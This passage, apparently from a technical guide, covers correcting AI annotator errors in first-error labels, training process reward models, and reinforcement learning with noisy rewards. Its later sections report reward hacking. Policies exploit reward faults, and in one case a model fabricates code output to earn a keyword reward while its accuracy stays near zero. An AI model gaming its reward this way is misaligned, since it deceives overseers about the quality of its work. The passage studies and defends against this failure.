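For single positions, the annotator may add very little. At step 1, its flags correlate so weakly with the true first errors that even unlimited annotator labels would increase the effective number of expert labels by only 16%. At step 5, the figure is 39%. PPI++ is therefore safer here than the unweighted estimator. But 200 labelled traces contain only about four first errors at step 1, which is too few for any estimator to give a precise hazard.

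Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ is not always the most efficient method when the outcome is something other than yes or no, as a step number is. The efficient estimator replaces each annotator verdict with the average expert result for that verdict. With grouped positions this is easy to do by hand:

1. Sort the expert-labelled traces by the annotator's verdict (early, middle, late or none).
2. Within each group, find the share whose true first error is early, middle, late or absent.
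3. Weight these shares by how often the annotator gives each verdict across all the traces.

The results are never negative and always add up to 100%, and no matrix has to be inverted. As before, the labelled traces must be a random sample from the policy under study.

### Where the assumptions fail

The step-by-step formulas assume that an annotator has an independent chance of detecting an error at every later step, but an annotator that accepts a false lemma will probably accept its consequences too. Suppose a five-step trace has an error at step 1 and Se is 0.70. If the annotator also had a 70% chance of flagging each later step, as in the medical model, it would pass the trace without any flag 0.2% of the time. If the chance at each later step, *r*, is 0.30, the figure is 7%, and if the annotator never recovers from a missed first error, it is 30%. A model that assumes independence would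 misclassify many of these unflagged traces as clean.

False alarms can also cluster in the same traces, in which case fewer clean traces are affected than if the errors were independent. A rate of 1% per step means an average of 0.4 false flags in each clean 40-step trace. If these flags always fell in groups of eight within a single trace, 5% of the traces would be affected, compared with 33% under independence. Researchers should therefore measure false alarms on whole clean traces of the relevant length rather than extrapolate from single steps.

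Error rates can also change with position and length. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators flagged early steps more often than late ones, so a single specificity for all steps is too simple. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared the step an AI annotator chose with human labels on failed multi-agent runs. The two were within one step of each other in 66% of the shorter runs and 45% of the longer ones. The true position of the first error may shift too. In *seqBench* (2025), first violations tended to come earlier when a problem required more logical steps or included distracting facts. A matrix estimated on short, easy traces is therefore unsuitable for long, hard ones.

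As with error rates, these corrections recover only what the chosen experts would have reported, and experts often disagree about the step. Suppose every first error is at step 10, but experts place a quarter of them at step 9 and another quarter at step 11. The estimated mean position is still right, but the estimated hazard at step 10 is about half its true value. Means and coarse groups are more robust than single-step hazards, as long as the disagreements are not mostly in one direction. To test this, researchers can have two experts label the same traces and repeat the analysis with each set of labels.

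### Positions in published studies

Several studies report error positions based on a model's labels without any of these corrections. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs and find the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the 88 runs that also had human labels, the median fault Claude found came 18% of the way through. The human labels marked the decisive mistake instead of the earliest fault. No human annotators applied Claude's instructions, which Wang, Wen and colleagues name as a limitation. Claude chose the same step as the human labels in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. Some of the earlier choices may be real origins that the human labels were not meant to capture, but others could be false alarms, and the comparison cannot separate them. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence about how early faults occur.

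*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first error fell, on average, between 23.7% and 31.4% of the way through a proof, depending on what information the policy received. GPT-5.2 did the first round of judging and researchers then checked its work, but the paper describes no correction for remaining mistakes. False flags can easily distort relative positions like these. On traces with no errors, an annotator that wrongly flagged 5% of steps would place the average "first error" 51% of the way through a ten-step trace, 35% through a 40-step trace and 19% through a 100-step trace. Longer reasoning could therefore seem to fail relatively earlier even when it contains no errors.

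Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, went further by building a scoring rule on uncorrected positions. Gemini-3-Pro labelled the steps of 2,100 traces by 14 models, and first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5. The researchers turned the resulting hazard into a penalty that is largest for early errors. A flag on step 1 removes 5 points out of 10, so a single false alarm there can halve the score of an error-free trace. Scores based on Gemini's labels correlated at 0.64 with human scores, but this doesn't show how often Gemini identified the right step. Adding the penalties for early errors and for unusual length raised the correlation only from 0.637 to 0.642. The human scores also included a penalty for early errors, so some agreement was built in.

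It is also unclear whether early errors deserve the larger penalty. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), changing an operator in a grade-school solution lowered accuracy by 69.7% at step 2 and by 80.8% at step 4, apparently because models had more chances to recover from the earlier mistake.

Leaving error positions uncorrected does less harm when the conclusion doesn't depend on small differences. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5's labels to test whether models become less confident at the step where they first go wrong. The largest average drop in any of the four models was 1.01 percentage points. In the check against ProcessBench, Opus 5.5 had marked the wrong step, or none, in 15% of erroneous traces. If 15% of the positions in the main study were also wrong and showed no drop, the true drop would be about 1.2 points, still far too small to serve as a warning of an error.

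## Using the labels to train reward models and policies

The corrections described so far adjust summary statistics, such as an error rate or an average position. But training uses each label individually, so a reward model can learn the annotator's mistakes, and a policy trained on the labels can learn to exploit those mistakes.

### From a first error to training targets

A first-error label determines a process reward model's training targets, which are 1 for each step before the error and 0 for the step containing it. In math-22, steps 0 and 1 have target 1, and step 2 has target 0. Training lowers the average loss over these steps. The loss is −log *q* for a step with target 1 and −log(1 − *q*) for a step with target 0, where *q* is the model's probability that the step is correct. For step 2, which contains a false cosine identity, the loss is 2.3 if the model gives the step a 90% chance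 of being correct and 0.1 if it gives it a 10% chance.

Steps 3 and 4, which follow the first error, usually get no target. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team removed all steps after the first error because they considered the validity of those steps irrelevant and thought they might confuse the model. In PRM800K, their human-labelled dataset, Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first error. Some later methods treat every step after the error as invalid.

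Neither approach suits models that repair their own mistakes. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore train a model to predict two probabilities for each step: that it breaks reasoning that was valid so far, and that it repairs reasoning that was not. Then

P(valid after the step) = P(valid before) × (1 − break) + P(invalid before) × repair

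Suppose the reasoning so far has a 90% chance of being valid, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking valid reasoning and a 30% chance of repairing invalid reasoning. The chance that the reasoning is valid after that step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%. Because the steps are linked, a final-answer label can influence the scores of earlier steps. In reinforcement learning, this model did 2.1% better on average than the Qwen team's model. Its score reflects whether an error remains unresolved, so it can be high after a first error that the trace later fixed.

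When an annotator flags the wrong step, the harm depends on whether that step comes before or after the real error. In math-22, the real error is a false identity in step 2. If the annotator flags step 1, a correct step gets a 0 and the real error drops out of the training data. If it flags step 4, the false identity gets a 1, and the reward model learns to accept it. The same happens if the annotator misses the error altogether.

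### What each source of labels measures

Human experts judge whether a step is correct, and an annotating model is meant to predict their judgement. *Monte Carlo estimation* instead measures how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. Researchers cut the trace after the step, have a model write several continuations, and compare the final answers with an answer key. The step's *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and its *hard label* is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

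These labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. The hard label marks a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 20% of its continuations, a hard label based on eight continuations will mark that step as correct 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% of the time. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed, the label will mark the step as wrong 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. With 32 continuations, the label will mark the correct step as wrong only 3% of the time, but it will mark the wrong step as correct more than 99.9% of the time.

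In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. The hard labels matched the human labels for only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven Qwen models wrote the continuations. The figure for the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was 63%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from each source. The Monte Carlo labels and those of the annotating model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, covered the same solutions, while the human labels came from PRM800K. The middle columns show F1 scores for locating first errors in ProcessBench. The last column shows how often the reward model chose a solution with the right answer from a set of eight.

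| Source of labels | Training samples | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four sources | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Annotating model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels had the best average F1 with less than a third of the data, although part of its lead may come from the different solutions in PRM800K. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels did best on easy problems but passed only 54.4% of the clean Omni-MATH traces. That low rate would be expected if Monte Carlo labels often mark correct steps on hard problems as wrong. The model trained on the annotator's labels had the opposite fault, passing 95.4% of the clean Omni-MATH traces but locating only 22.3% of the errors.

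The ranking reverses in the last column, but the differences there are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three models. Judging by the final answer also favours a model that predicts correct answers, whether or not the reasoning is sound, so it is a poor test of process labels.

### Keeping only labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the annotating model and Monte Carlo estimation agreed on the location of the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this *consensus filter*. A reward model trained on this subset located errors about as well as one trained on all the annotating model's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

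For a larger run, they filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after filtering, although there had been little difference before. A reward model can also outperform a model that helped label its data. The 7-billion-parameter model they released has an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, while its annotator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores 61.2. The filter doesn't account for all of the improvement, since the training set was also much larger than in the first comparison.

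What the filter removes follows from what the two methods measure:

| Case | Annotating model | Monte Carlo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step that ruins the answer, and the annotator spots it | Error | Error | Kept, correctly labelled |
| Wrong step that ruins the answer, but the annotator believes it | No error | Error | Discarded |
| Wrong step that continuations can recover from, and the annotator spots it | Error | No error | Discarded |
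| Wrong step that continuations can recover from, and the annotator misses it | No error | No error | Kept as clean |
| Correct step that the annotator rejects and no continuation can complete | Error | Error | Kept as wrong |

The answer key gives some protection against errors that both models share. If the annotator and the model writing the continuations both treat the false cosine identity as true, the continuations will still end in the wrong answer, and the filter will remove the trace because the labels disagree. But the reward model is then never trained on that error. Errors in traces that reach the right answer are a worse problem, because Monte Carlo labels will nearly always pass those traces. The filter therefore discards the traces where the annotator caught an error and keeps the ones where it missed an error, labelled as clean. The annotator is most likely to miss these errors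 on hard problems, especially when both models come from the same family, as they did here.

The released model still learned to find such errors despite this bias. It located 56.0% of the errors in the 259 Omni-MATH traces with a right answer and faulty reasoning, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on human labels. It probably learned to recognise them from similar errors in wrong-answer traces. These figures do not show how much better it would be without the mislabelled traces.

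### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If researchers know how often the annotator is wrong, they can change the training loss instead of discarding data. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave a formula for this. Se, Sp and *J* have the same meaning as before, but for single steps. Let *L*(wrong) and *L*(correct) be the ordinary losses if the step's true label were "wrong" or "correct". The corrected losses are

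flagged step: [Sp × *L*(wrong) − (1 − Se) × *L*(correct)] / *J*

unflagged step: [Se × *L*(correct) − (1 − Sp) × *L*(wrong)] / *J*

The earlier annotator has Se = 0.73, Sp = 0.96 and *J* = 0.69. If the reward model gives a step an 80% chance of being correct, the ordinary losses are *L*(correct) = 0.22 and *L*(wrong) = 1.61. The corrected loss is 2.15 if the annotator flags the step and 0.14 if it doesn't. If the step is wrong, the corrected loss averages 0.73 × 2.15 + 0.27 × 0.14 = 1.61. If it is correct, the average is 0.04 × 2.15 + 0.96 × 0.14 = 0.22. Both averages match the losses a perfect label would give.

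Without the correction, the reward model learns to predict how often the annotator would flag a step, which is 0.04 + 0.69 × P(wrong). That exceeds one half only when the chance of an error is above 67%, so the reward model accepts some steps that are more likely wrong than right. The correction removes this bias but makes training noisier, and Natarajan and colleagues' bound on the sampling error grows in proportion to 1/*J*. In their tests on artificial data, the corrected methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels flipped.

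The formula assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the step is correct. Suppose the same annotator catches 90% of calculation slips but only 20% of missing cases, and three quarters of the errors are slips, so its overall sensitivity is about 0.73. After correction, the reward model will estimate the chance that a step with a missing case is wrong as (0.20 − 0.04)/0.69 = 23%, when it should be 100%. For slips, the same calculation gives 125%, which is impossible. More labels from the same annotator would not change either figure. The correction also fails if the rates were measured on a different policy's steps, since sensitivity varies between policies.

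*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a corrected loss that allows error rates to vary from item to item. To use it, researchers would need the annotator's error rate for each kind of step, but with a calibration set of a few hundred traces they can estimate these rates only for broad categories.

### Repairing labels before and during training

Xie and colleagues try to repair individual Monte Carlo labels without knowing any error rates. Their method has two stages:

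1. A language model reads each continuation that reached the right answer and checks whether it did so by explicitly correcting the step being labelled. If so, the continuation no longer counts as a success for that step.
2. The researchers train a reward model on the repaired labels and have it score every training step. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label. They then train the model again, and repeat the process several times.

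The first stage deals with wrong steps that the continuations recovered from. It raised label accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2% when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both wrote the continuations and acted as the judge. The second stage is mainly for correct steps whose continuations all failed, where there is no later correction to look for.

A reward model trained on 128,000 traces had an average F1 on ProcessBench of 30.4 with the original Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 after the first stage of repair and 57.4 after both. That is still below the 73.5 of the Qwen team's model, which was trained on about 12 times as many samples. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on the repaired labels accepted only 61.9% of the error-free traces, which suggests that many correct steps on hard problems still had the wrong label.

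The second stage works best when the wrong labels are scattered. If only a few copies of a valid argument are mislabeled, the reward model will learn from the others and disagree with those few labels, which reveals the errors. The method cannot be expected to remove consistent errors, because a reward model will confidently learn a wrong label that nearly every copy shares and will not disagree with it.

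### When the labels reward a policy

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy writes traces, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write traces like those with high rewards. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several traces on the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

With an imperfect annotator, a clean trace earns a reward with probability Sp and a faulty one with probability 1 − Se. The difference is *J*. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed what follows if the annotator's errors are random. If *p* is the policy's probability of writing a faulty trace, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

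rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J*/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

When *J* is positive, *p* falls towards zero, and random errors only slow this fall. When *J* is zero, the policy learns nothing, and when *J* is negative, it gets worse. The researchers found the same reversal at *J* = 0 when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs.

Slower learning still means a worse result when the training run is short. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect rewards. According to its summary of the Python experiment, accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards. At *J* = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Models also differ in how many reward errors they tolerate. In one of the reviewed studies, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached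 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage, because the policy can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals and built faults into the reward. When the reward rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. Rejecting these correct answers only delayed learning, because the policy could find other correct answers that the reward accepted.

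Accepting wrong work was more harmful. In one test, any answer containing a chosen word earned the reward. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect reward, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model added "Certainly" to mostly sound reasoning, but when the word was "python" it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start of training and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. Common behaviour leads to collapse if it accompanies wrong answers, but if it accompanies correct ones, accuracy tends to plateau because every trace soon earns the full reward.

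The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A reward that accepted answers slightly above or below the true value led to a plateau. A reward that accepted such answers on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy in one direction.

An annotator that shares the policy's false beliefs also makes patterned errors. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, simulated an extreme case by replacing the answer key with wrong answers from the model they were training. Final accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points lower than with the true key, but the average reward during training was 149% higher because the model already tended to give those answers. They also tried a correction for noisy rewards with half of the key replaced. Even with the true noise rates, it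 brought no consistent improvement. Like the loss correction, it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

Zhu and Kang's study and most of the others reward final answers, so they are indirect evidence about first-error labels. But in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on the scores of two process reward models, including the Qwen team's filtered one. In both cases, the policy came to earn high rewards while its accuracy stayed near zero.

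Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from labeling errors depends less on how often the annotator makes them than on whether the policy can find and repeat the faulty reasoning that the annotator accepts. The controlled experiments support this well. How far it applies beyond Qwen models is less certain, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used one.

### How the annotator's accuracy goes out of date

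Training shifts a policy towards whatever the annotator accepts, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the annotator misses. Suppose a policy errs in 300 of 1,000 traces and the annotator, with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.96, catches 219 of them. If training removes 90% of the errors the annotator catches and none of those it misses, 22 caught errors and 81 missed ones remain. The policy's error rate has fallen from 30% to 10.3%, but the annotator's sensitivity has also fallen, from 0.73 to 0.21. The annotator now flags about 58 traces, and correcting that count with the original sensitivity and specificity gives an estimated error rate of 2.6%, a quarter of the true rate.

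Direct evidence of such drift is limited. Gupta and Joshi cite a process reward model that became less accurate as the policy trained, and a run that rewarded agreement with the policy's own majority answer. In that run, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 updates while the reward itself kept rising. Most published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, so they wouldn't show a decline during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing the annotator on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

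Two measurements may be too few to stop a failing run. In one of the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the reward was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about update 50 of 500. A reasonable schedule for a run of that length would therefore put several checks near the beginning:

| When | Traces for experts to label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 100 erroneous and 100 clean traces from the starting policy | Measure sensitivity and specificity |
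| Updates 25, 50 and 100, then every 100 | 50 new traces that the annotator accepted and 20 that it flagged, each group drawn at random | Estimate the true error rate and compare its trend with the reward |
| After a sudden change in reward, length or style | 20 of the traces with the highest reward | Look for a shared fault |
| After training | 200 new traces drawn at random | Estimate the final error rate |

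If the reward rises but the true error rate doesn't fall, researchers should stop training, return to the last checkpoint that passed, and improve the annotator before continuing. The regular checks can detect only large changes. A rise from 5 to 15 errors among 50 accepted traces is clear evidence of a problem, but a rise from 5 to 8 could easily be due to chance. Checking 70 olympiad proofs would take over 100 hours at 90 minutes each. On problems with a short answer, researchers can compare every trace with the answer key between checks, which takes little effort but misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

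Trusted labels can also serve as rewards. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect reward on every tenth update, runs that would otherwise have plateaued recovered most of the lost accuracy. Preventing a collapse required a perfect reward on every second update. The policies mostly kept the behaviour that triggered the false reward and combined it with correct reasoning, so an annotator with the same fault still could not have told their right answers from their wrong ones.
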